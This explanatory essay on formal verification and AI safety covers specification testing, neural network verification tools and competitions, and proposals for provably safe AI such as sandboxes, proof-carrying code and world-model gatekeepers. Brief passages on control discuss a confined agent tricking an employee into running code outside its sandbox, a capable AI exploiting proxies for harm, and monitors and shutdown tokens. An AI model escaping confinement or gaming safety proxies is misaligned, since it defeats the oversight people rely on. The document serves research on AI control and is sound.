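The examples used to test a specification have to include wrong answers, because a specification that accepts everything would pass a test made only of correct answers. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 small programs. Four of the specifications had conditions that were too weak or too strong. The researchers added tests that should fail, and Claude then corrected all four.

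Mutation, or deliberately introducing mistakes, is a way to test the check itself, as DeepMind did when it restored two old bugs in Signal. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mutated the specifications instead. They made 943 versions that each differed from the original in a known way, and their tests caught 81.8%. As expected, the tests missed all 72 versions that demanded more of the output than the original did, because the program's output happened to meet the extra demand and so no correct example could expose it. Mutation also shows only whether a check catches the mistakes that somebody thought to introduce.

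The same study found that only 42.3% of AI-written specifications that passed Verus also passed three further checks. That figure probably overstates the problem, because more than half of the flagged specifications failed only an automatic comparison with a reference, which even an equivalent specification can fail.

Translating a specification back into English makes it easier to compare with the original request. In *claimcheck*, one AI model describes the specification without seeing the request, and a second compares the two descriptions. The first model isn't shown the request because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to read sorting into the specification. In one case, the request was to remove the front element of an array, but the description showed that, because of one wrong index, the specification called for removing the last element.

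Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so a judge couldn't do well just by spotting edits. Back-translation raised the average score by 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points over a single model given the same background information. In a related version of the test, the benefit almost disappeared with the strongest judge. The method still missed about 12% of the faulty Lean statements.

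People have to review something eventually, but they make mistakes too. *VerusEval* measured the AI's work against reference specifications, but a closer look at 61 suspicious ones found possible defects in 36. The reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* often disagreed with each other, and the majority approved two translations that Lean later showed to be wrong.

Reducing how much people have to review therefore helps. One simple theorem about the whole system can make errors in the intermediate specifications harmless, as the console theorem in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* does for xv6. If function A calls function B, the proof of A fails when B's specification guarantees too little, and the proof of B fails when that specification guarantees too much. But this only works if someone can describe the system's desired behaviour simply.

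### From compression to open-ended assistance

How simply someone can do this depends on the kind of software. No benchmark ranks software this way, but the examples so far suggest a rough order, from easiest to hardest:

| Software | What a specification can require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Decompressing a file returns the original | Whether the file gets smaller |
| Cryptographic functions | The code computes what the standard defines | Whether the standard is secure |
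| Compilers | Compiled code behaves like the source | Whether the definition of the language is right |
| Kernels and databases | Each operation has a stated effect | Which guarantees users need |
| Business software | Accounts balance, and only managers approve refunds | Rules and exceptions that nobody wrote down |
| User interfaces | "Cancel" never sends a payment | Whether people understand the screen |
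| Open-ended assistance | The assistant never spends more than $100 | Whether its help is any good |

Compression comes first because its main requirement fits on one line and doesn't depend on how the program works. Even this requirement is incomplete, since a program that returns every file unchanged would satisfy it, but anyone can see that from the file size.

Further down the table, people have more decisions to make. For a queue that several parts of a program share, Tolmach and Klaus ask whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations are indivisible, and what happens if memory runs out. Two good engineers could answer differently, and the right answer may be a matter of preference. Specula found that the database MongoDB can report data as committed once most servers hold it in memory, before it is on disk. This breaks a textbook guarantee, but the developers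 chose it to make writing data faster.

Nobody has a precise requirement for a clear screen, useful advice or "cause no harm", so the main difficulty comes before anyone translates the requirement into logic. Engineers can still prove that such software stays within narrow limits, like the spending limit, without defining everything it should do well.

### Will AI remove this bottleneck too?

Others besides Tolmach and Klaus see specification as a bottleneck. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) treats specification and proof as separate barriers. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) adds that traditional tools are built to check programs against specifications and offer little help in judging the specifications themselves.

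Specula is the best evidence that AI will ease this bottleneck as well. Its developers had spent months writing TLA+ specifications for ZooKeeper and for Asterinas, an operating system. Specula works without human help and takes between 1.4 and 9.9 hours per system. It found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in 48 systems. The team reported 89 of the bugs, and the systems' developers had confirmed 68 when the paper appeared.

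However, mistakes in a specification matter less when finding bugs than when proving their absence. If Specula gets an invariant wrong, it may raise a false alarm, but it then tries to reproduce the bug in the real code and can discard the alarm if that fails. If it misses an invariant, it finds fewer bugs. But if the specification for a proof of correctness omits a requirement, the proof doesn't guarantee that the code meets it, and no failed test or proof reveals the omission.

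Specula also works out what a system should do from its code, comments, tests and bug reports. This works well for mature software with years of written discussion, but new software has no such record. Relying on the code is risky too. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that AI models wrote for faulty programs. When a specification wrongly allowed the faulty program to pass, it was more often because the code had misled the model than because the specification was merely too weak.

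Cheng, Su and colleagues doubt that the next generation of models will overcome these weaknesses by itself. The results for mathematics are more encouraging about translation. The share of translations accepted on the first attempt rose from 21% with GPT-5.2 to 83% with its successors. Translating a clear requirement into logic mostly takes labour, which AI is quickly reducing.

Deciding what the requirement should be is a structural cause of the gap, but AI can make the decision easier. It can ask about cases a request leaves open, or show someone an output the specification allows and ask whether it is acceptable. Most people who want a sorted list would immediately reject an empty one, even if they couldn't read the specification. AI could also explain MongoDB's choice and write a specification for either option, but the people responsible for the data would still have to decide how much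 of it they are willing to lose in a power failure.

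## What can be proved about a neural network

It is fairly easy to prove that ordinary code enforces a spending limit on an AI assistant, but much harder to prove something about the assistant's own decisions, because they come from a neural network.

The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies numbers, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats. The network's behavior depends almost entirely on its weights (or parameters), a large table of numbers. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network does well on examples, so nobody chooses an individual weight or decides what it is for.

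The seL4 team could state that each backward link in a queue must point to the right thread, because its programmers had designed the queue. A trained network has no such design, so nobody has a specification for its middle layers, knows an invariant that each layer preserves, or can see where to divide the proof into modules. Most research therefore tries to prove properties that involve only the network's inputs and outputs.

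### Robustness

The standard property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For an input x and a distance ε, the query is whether this is true:

```
for every input x' whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most ε:
    the network gives x' the same label as x
```

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If ε is one step of brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each number can take up to three values. A proof covers every combination of these values, which can be as many as 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

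Robustness is a weak property by itself, since a network that labels every image "cat" has it. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, one network labelled 83.54% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04% for changes of up to two brightness steps. Another labelled 57.19% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.49% for changes of up to eight steps. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of these images correctly, so making a network easy to certify currently means giving up a lot of accuracy.

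### Bounds on a network with two units

A typical network consists of many small units. Each adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y  = 2.5 - h1 - h2
```

The label is A if y is positive and B otherwise. For the input (0, 0), y is 2.5, so the label is A. Is it still A for every input within distance ε = 1?

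The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest possible value at each step. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, and h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. The method's lower bound on y is therefore 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, so it cannot prove that the label stays the same.

But this worst case can't happen, because h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1. The bounds became loose at the last step, which treated h1 and h2 as unrelated although they depend on the same inputs.

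Splitting into cases fixes this. Once we know whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the network is just a linear formula:

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | h1 + h2 equals | which is at most | so y is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive or 0 | positive or 0 | 2 × x1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| positive or 0 | negative | x1 + x2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| negative | positive or 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

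y is positive in every case, so the network is robust at this distance. The cost is that n units can need up to 2ⁿ cases. A network with 300 units, which is tiny by modern standards, could need about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many units stay on one side of zero for all the allowed inputs and need no split, but large networks still leave far too many.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a property is NP-complete. A fast method for all networks would therefore also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows of one.

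One way to see why is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause:

```
clause = 1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - (1 - c))
```

The result is 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. Adding up the results gives the number of satisfied clauses. The network also has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, which takes two more ReLUs for each variable. For example, ReLU(a) − 2 × ReLU(a − 0.5) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input satisfies every clause and keeps all these extra terms at 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

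NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many puzzles are easy. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools solved all 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables, although 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Because the problem is NP-complete rather than undecidable, every one of these queries can be answered in principle, and the obstacle is time.

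### Better bounds and fewer cases

The tool α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It replaces the fixed smallest and largest values with straight lines that depend on the inputs. When a ReLU's input z lies between −2 and 2, for instance, its output is never above the line z/2 + 1. In the small network this gives:

```
h1 + h2  <=  (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 - x2)/2 + 1  =  x1 + 2  <=  3
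```

The two x2 terms cancel, so this method keeps some of the connection that the simple one lost. The lower bound on y improves from −1.5 to −0.5. That still isn't enough, so the tool splits on a unit, which is called branch and bound. If x1 + x2 is negative, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, so y is at least 0.5 and this half is proved. The other half needs one more split. The proof takes three cases instead of four, and in a large network savings like this can determine whether the proof finishes.

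The network's label is stable for any distance ε below 1.25. Without splitting, the simple bounds can prove this only up to 0.625, and the straight lines up to about 0.83.

The Greek letters in the tool's name stand for numbers it tunes to tighten the bounds. Many lines can bound a ReLU's output from below, and α sets the slope of the one used. β sets how much weight the bound gives to the conditions introduced by splitting. The tool runs these calculations on graphics processors. If it succeeds, the guarantee is deterministic and covers every input in the range. Given unlimited time, it could settle any robustness query about a ReLU network, but it usually runs out of time on hard ones.

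### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network would label a share p of all noisy copies "cat", where p is more than half. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the new classifier then returns "cat" for every input within this straight-line distance:

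```
radius = σ * Φ⁻¹(p)
```

A fraction p of a normal distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the mean. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, all the copies labelled "cat" lie on one side of a flat boundary and the input moves straight towards the other side. Even then, more than half of the copies are labelled "cat" until the input has moved by the full radius.

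The method works on a network of any size, given enough compute to run the network thousands of times per answer. But the guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and because p is estimated from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the largest radius one can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ.

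### Network sizes in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2025. A query counts as settled if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | A state certified as safe never leads to an unsafe one | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about its advice | 186 of 186 |
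| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness to one brightness step | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Robustness | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Robustness when between one and all of the pixels change | 18 of 18 |

The three lowest rates understate how well the tool works, because the queries behind them left out images that a basic method could certify.

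ACAS Xu is the best measure of progress. The first attempts to verify it took from seconds to days per query, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They found counterexamples for 47 of the queries.

The rules for ACAS Xu and the controllers cover large ranges of situations, which is possible partly because these networks have only two to six inputs. The certificate for a controller describes a set of states that the system never leaves, so it is an invariant like those in ordinary program proofs. The image classifiers have thousands of inputs, and the proofs about them cover only small changes to chosen images.

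The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query about VGG16 but failed to settle more than a third of those about transformers with fewer than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 queries allowed only a few pixels to change, which probably keeps most units from crossing zero.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 queries. Its new language for stating properties can also describe relations between several networks, or between several runs of one network. But the networks have hardly grown. VGG16, which has been in the competition since 2022, is still the largest network in the 2026 overview.

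Frontier developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, but Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* mentions models with up to trillions of parameters. A model with one trillion would be about 7,000 times as large as VGG16 and 13 million times as large as the biggest of these vision transformers. Queries about it would also be harder. The competition's robustness queries concern a single run of an image classifier, but a language model runs again for every word or part of a word it writes, and each new input includes its earlier output.

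### Transformers

Frontier language models are transformers, whose outputs are especially hard to bound. Their attention layers combine information from different words. To decide how much weight each word gets, an attention layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which turns the results into proportions. Multiplication quickly makes simple bounds loose. If x lies between −1 and 1, treating x × x as a product of two unrelated numbers gives a range from −1 to 1, although a square can't be negative.

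Several papers try to tighten these bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) replaces an approximate treatment of softmax with an exact optimisation. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) also focuses on attention. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts with a rough approximation and refines it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the work over many processors, using techniques for training very large models.

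*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies claims about attention heads in two real language models, BERT-tiny and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), such as which word a head gives the most weight. Researchers usually establish such a claim for one sentence, but the certificate extends it to a set of similar inputs.

The result depended on the shape of that set. The usual range of small numerical changes around each BERT-tiny input gave the same uninformative result for two different heads, but a set fitted to five paraphrases of a sentence distinguished them. Ordinary robustness is less useful for language than for images, because sentences with the same meaning can have quite different numbers, while a small change in an image's numbers changes the picture only slightly.

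### How far to trust a verifier

A neural network verifier is part of the trusted base, and most are large programs that nobody has proved correct. When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it usually provides no checkable proof. Kaulen and colleagues say the verification competition may eventually require such proofs. For now, a team loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one.

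The α,β-CROWN team proposed a test for this problem, made up of 50 false properties with counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. In 2025, their tool found all 50 counterexamples. But NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and another tool, CORA, reported 18.

Rounding also causes trouble. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, much as the binary search proof assumed integers of unlimited size, but networks run on rounded numbers. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, one tool, NNV, went from 0 wrong answers on the CIFAR-100 queries to 19. In 2026 the organisers reran every counterexample in a fixed environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the network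 runs.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove things about it by checking fewer cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, that pick the largest of several numbers. The paper draws on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what calculation a trained network performs.

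Suppose the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy. But these networks give most of their attention to the largest number and copy it to the output, and a much shorter proof can use this. It considers only the largest number, its closest competitor, and the last number in the list, where the network produces its answer. That leaves 64³ combinations, or about 262,000. For each one, the proof checks whether the attention left over for smaller numbers is too weak to change the result. It gives only a lower limit on the accuracy, because it assumes the worst case for everything it leaves out.

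*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, although it may then be too low to be useful. The explanation's role is similar to that of the unproved search in Leroy's register allocator. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving the result and found that more accurate explanations gave better guarantees, so the method can also measure how good an explanation is.

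A follow-up by Wu and colleagues, also from 2024, applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The proofs ran three times as fast as testing every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. This is progress on a harder task, but the networks were still small enough to test on every input, so their accuracy could be established without a proof.

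*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores another way to replace a network with something simpler. A weighted automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a number attached to each step between them, which makes it much easier to analyse than a transformer. A proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only if someone also shows how closely the two agree, as in a refinement proof.

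### Errors without structure

Gross and colleagues identified "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. An explanation accounts for most of what a network does but leaves small differences with no apparent pattern. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where they don't.

Suppose an explanation leaves 100 such errors, each at most 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, their total will usually be below 0.1. A proof that uses only their maximum sizes has to allow for a total error of 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost certainly choose it, but this proof can't establish that. In a deep network, later layers can amplify the errors from earlier ones.

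This also limits how much interpretability can help with proofs about large models. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers have been too pessimistic and can now understand most neurons in even the largest models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a Goodfire experiment that removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model and increased its average error by only 2.9%. Someone who wants to understand the model can therefore ignore most of the activity. But a proof about every input has to account for that activity, because a low average error still allows large errors on rare inputs.

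Two leading laboratories have also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, where fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The Anthropic team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. It has had more success turning that activity into readable text, though the resulting monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor can provide evidence about what a model is doing, but it cannot prove how the model will behave on inputs that nobody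 has tried.

### What better AI provers would change

Better AI would probably help most by reducing the computation needed for search. For example, two people at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build a tool called vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition, ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years. AI could also find tighter bounds and choose better splits.

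It could also help design networks that are easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 queries about six image classifiers within the limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The failure rate was 14.33% for one network and 6.58% for a narrower one with nearly the same accuracy. A developer who cares about proof could choose the narrower network, as the seL4 team avoided features of C that would have made its kernel harder to verify.

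Proof length is a harder barrier to overcome. When a network violates a robustness property, the input that causes the violation is short evidence of it, but when the property holds, there may be no short proof. Most complexity theorists believe that the complexity classes NP and coNP are different. If they are right, then in any proof system, some robust networks have only impractically long proofs of robustness, and even a perfect AI prover couldn't find shorter ones. Nobody knows whether useful networks are among them. AI might discover simple mechanisms in useful networks that people have missed, or training might be able to produce networks with mechanisms simple enough to prove things about.

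Neither improvement would provide a formal definition of "honest" or "harmless". The nearest thing in the competition is a set of queries about sentence classifiers. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can say it isn't. A language model turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. Each query covers the smallest box that contains the numbers for several paraphrases of a sentence. The task is to determine whether the network gives every point in that box the right label.

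In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries about this classifier and a similar one for medical questions, proving 433 and finding counterexamples to 647. But a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers only the box, and a new paraphrase might fall outside it. Even a classifier that recognised every such question wouldn't stop the chatbot from lying in its answer.

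A definition of honesty would have to specify what a piece of text asserts and what the model believes, and nobody can yet state either precisely enough for a proof. Interpretability research might eventually identify something inside a model that works like a belief, but people would still have to decide whether the definition should use it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues guarantees about probabilities, which may be more realistic for large models, but proving that unsafe outputs are rare still requires a rule for deciding which outputs are unsafe.

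Some narrow properties don't need such a definition. "The model never outputs this password" is precise because a computer can compare two pieces of text. Proving it for a frontier model is far beyond current verifiers, but ordinary code can enforce it by checking each output, as with the spending limit.

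## Proposals to prove AI systems safe, and the objections

The spending limit works because ordinary code controls the AI assistant's access to the money. Some researchers want to extend this idea to far more capable AI systems, so that safety rests on proof as well as on training and testing. How realistic this is depends on whether the proof covers the software that confines the AI system, the code the system writes, or the effects of its actions in the world.

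Engineers can already prove properties of software, whoever wrote it. To prove something about an AI system's effects outside the computer, they also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can write one that is good enough.

### What a proved sandbox guarantees

A sandbox is an environment that restricts a program to the files, memory and connections someone has given it. The isolation proofs for seL4 and xv6 cover any program, whether a student or a superintelligent AI system wrote it. If the proof's assumptions hold, the program cannot change the kernel's memory. In the helicopter tests, seL4 confined attackers who already controlled a complete copy of Linux, and such attackers are a fair stand-in for a hostile AI agent.

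Proving that a sandbox works does not make the actions it permits safe. Suppose an agent may send email, but only to employees of one company. A proof can establish that no message goes anywhere else, but it can't rule out a message that tricks an employee into running a program outside the sandbox. The operator may also give the agent more access than it needs, and the hardware may leak secrets through timing. An agent with no connections is the easiest to confine, but it can't do much useful work.

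### Code that carries its own proof

Someone who receives a program from an untrusted source can also demand a proof that it is safe. The computer scientist George Necula developed this approach, known as proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. The receiver sets a safety policy, such as "never read outside the array". The sender supplies the program and a proof that it follows the policy, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program.

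This example adds up the n elements of an array. The sender supplies the invariant along with the code:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:                 invariant: 0 <= i <= n
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The receiver's software works out what has to be true for the program to follow the policy:

- 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, so the invariant holds at the start;
- if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n, so a[i] exists;
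- if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n, so each pass preserves the invariant.

The sender's proof has to establish all three. If somebody changes the loop condition to i <= n, the program tries to read a[n], which doesn't exist. The second statement is then false when i equals n, so its proof fails and the receiver rejects the program. But if somebody changes the plus sign before a[i] to a minus, the proof still works. The program now gives the wrong total, but it still reads only the array, which is all the policy requires.

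The receiver has to trust the proof checker and the software that works out which statements must be proved, but not the sender. This makes the method well suited to code written by AI.

A related technique runs on most computers with Java. Since 2006, Java compilers have been able to attach notes about the types of values at certain points in a program. Java checks the code against these notes before running it, so a faulty compiler cannot make Java treat a number as a memory address. Linux does something similar for eBPF programs, which users can load into the kernel, but its checker has to construct the safety argument itself. This makes the checker more complicated, and attackers have taken control of the kernel by exploiting mistakes in how it calculates the range of values a number could have.

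These systems check simple properties. The AI-written proofs of 2026 suggest that senders could soon supply proofs of much stronger ones.

### A plan to run only proved code

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed making proof-carrying code the basis of AI safety. AI would discover algorithms, write the code and prove it correct. People would control the specifications with help from AI, but AI would never write the proof checker.

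Their plan removes most neural networks from the systems that people end up using. They argue that neural networks are valuable because they are good at learning, and that once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently. A language model could write that code, or interpretability tools could extract the algorithm from the network's weights. But they concede that an AI system might need human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, and by then the plan could be too late. Extraction is also far from ready, since researchers still can't fully explain how frontier models work.

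The plan extends to hardware. A chip would run code only if it came with a suitable proof, and devices such as drones would check each action against formal rules before carrying it out. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, for example, a chip that needs a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, which a regulator could withhold to shut down an AI system. This rule is easy to specify because a valid token, unlike a dangerous AI system, can be defined precisely.

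They also write that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving a false theorem. The false proofs that passed Lean's checker in 2026 show that this depends on the checker having no bugs. They propose keeping the checker tiny, and cite one for the proof language Metamath written in only 300 lines of Python. A checker that small is much easier to get right, though it still relies on Python and the computer it runs on.

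Checking can also take a lot of computing, as with the Fermat proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a device could store a record of the proofs it has already checked, so it would check each program's proof only once.

A harder problem is that the plan protects people only if every powerful chip enforces it, and a manufacturer could leave out the check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards, which governments and companies would have to agree on no matter how easy proofs become to produce.

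### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts:

- a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI system's actions;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

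Suppose an AI system controls the water level in a reservoir. Let e be the distance in metres between the actual level and the target. Each hour, rain and water use can change the level by up to a metre in either direction:

```
world model:     next e = e + pump + d, with d anywhere from -1 to 1
specification:   e stays between -2 and 2
```

A simple controller corrects half the error each hour, so pump is −e/2 and the next error is e/2 + d. If e lies between −2 and 2, then e/2 lies between −1 and 1, and adding d keeps the total between −2 and 2. The specification is therefore an invariant, and by induction it holds for every later hour.

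A neural network might do better than the simple controller, perhaps by using less electricity. Nobody has to understand the network to use it safely, because a small program called a gatekeeper can check each action it proposes. If e + pump is between −1 and 1, the next level will be safe, so the gatekeeper allows the action. Otherwise it uses the simple controller. For example, if e is 1.6 and the network proposes lowering the level by 0.2, a wet hour could push the error to 2.4. The gatekeeper therefore uses the simple controller, which lowers the level by 0.8 and keeps the next error to at most 1.8.

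Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reason to prove things about the world model and the system's outputs instead of about the network. The rules of chess are much simpler than the strategy of a strong chess program, and the rules in other domains may also be simpler than the strategies of the systems that work in them.

But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a storm adds 1.5 metres in an hour, the level can end up 2.5 metres too high. The proof would still be correct, because it was based on the assumption that a storm couldn't add that much.

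A world model can include two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty assigns probabilities, such as a 5% chance of heavy rain. Knightian uncertainty gives only a range of possibilities, as the reservoir model does for d, so the proof must cover every value in the range.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
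|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Ordinary language, interpreted by another AI system | A formal account of everything people want |
| Verifier | Informal tests | A proof, or a proved limit on the probability of failure |

They do not expect every system to reach the strong versions. For example, an engineer might use a rigorous model of a robot's sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

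### Certifying a DNA sequence

Laboratories can order custom DNA, and biosecurity experts worry that AI could help someone design a dangerous virus. Among other applications, Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

The specification has to define harmful use and set the limit. A limit of zero would be too strict, because many sequences that researchers need have some conceivable harmful use.

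The world model then has to predict what a sequence would do in the human body and, for a virus, how it might spread. It also has to account for what people might do with the sequence, such as inserting it into human cells. Two equally harmful molecules carry different risks if one is much easier to misuse.

The verifier would have to derive an upper bound on the risk from all this. Suppose the maximum allowed risk is one in a million, but biologists know so little about a sequence that the model can only place its risk between zero and 20%. Even a perfect verifier could not approve that sequence. Leaving the less likely dangers out of the model would make a proof possible but worthless.

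In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson makes the same point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the best simulations as evidence. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to show all its effects.

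Omohundro replied that he had something much simpler in mind. A safety board would approve sequences, and the synthesis machine would make only those. But he and Tegmark had themselves proposed the more ambitious version that the critics objected to, writing that AI would not synthesise designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". The 2024 framework includes both versions, since it also proposes machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

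| | Judge any sequence | Block listed pathogens | Make only approved sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Biology, medicine and human behaviour | How the machine turns an order into DNA | How the machine turns an order into DNA |
| Specification | The risk stays below a limit | Nothing on the list gets made | Nothing gets made without the board's approval |
| Verifier | Has to derive a limit on the risk | Has to prove the machine's design correct | Has to prove the machine's design correct |
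| Left to people | Choosing the limit and trusting the biology | Keeping the list complete | Judging each sequence |

The approved-list version could use digital signatures:

```
make_dna(order, signature):
    if the signature is the board's and matches this order:
        synthesise(order)
    else:
        refuse
```

A proof would have to show that the machine cannot start synthesis any other way, and that it makes exactly the sequence the board signed. AI agents now do ordinary verification tasks like this well. But the theorem does not cover biology, so it does not rule out a mistake by the board or a harmful combination of sequences that the board approved separately.

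Blocking only the items on a list is more convenient for researchers, because the machine will make anything else. But it lets through dangers that nobody has listed yet. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this problem with any proxy for harm, which may work well in normal use but fail once a capable AI system searches for ways to satisfy it.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson's main objection, which applies to much more than DNA, is that a proof is about symbols and the physical world rarely matches them exactly. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out failures from certain faults in the program, but not from the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures,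 perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Similarly, engineers prove properties of the simplified models inside self-driving cars, but no one has proved that any of these cars won't crash.

Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, replied that the framework doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero, but a specification can limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Dickson accepts that such models are useful but says they produce estimates, not guarantees.

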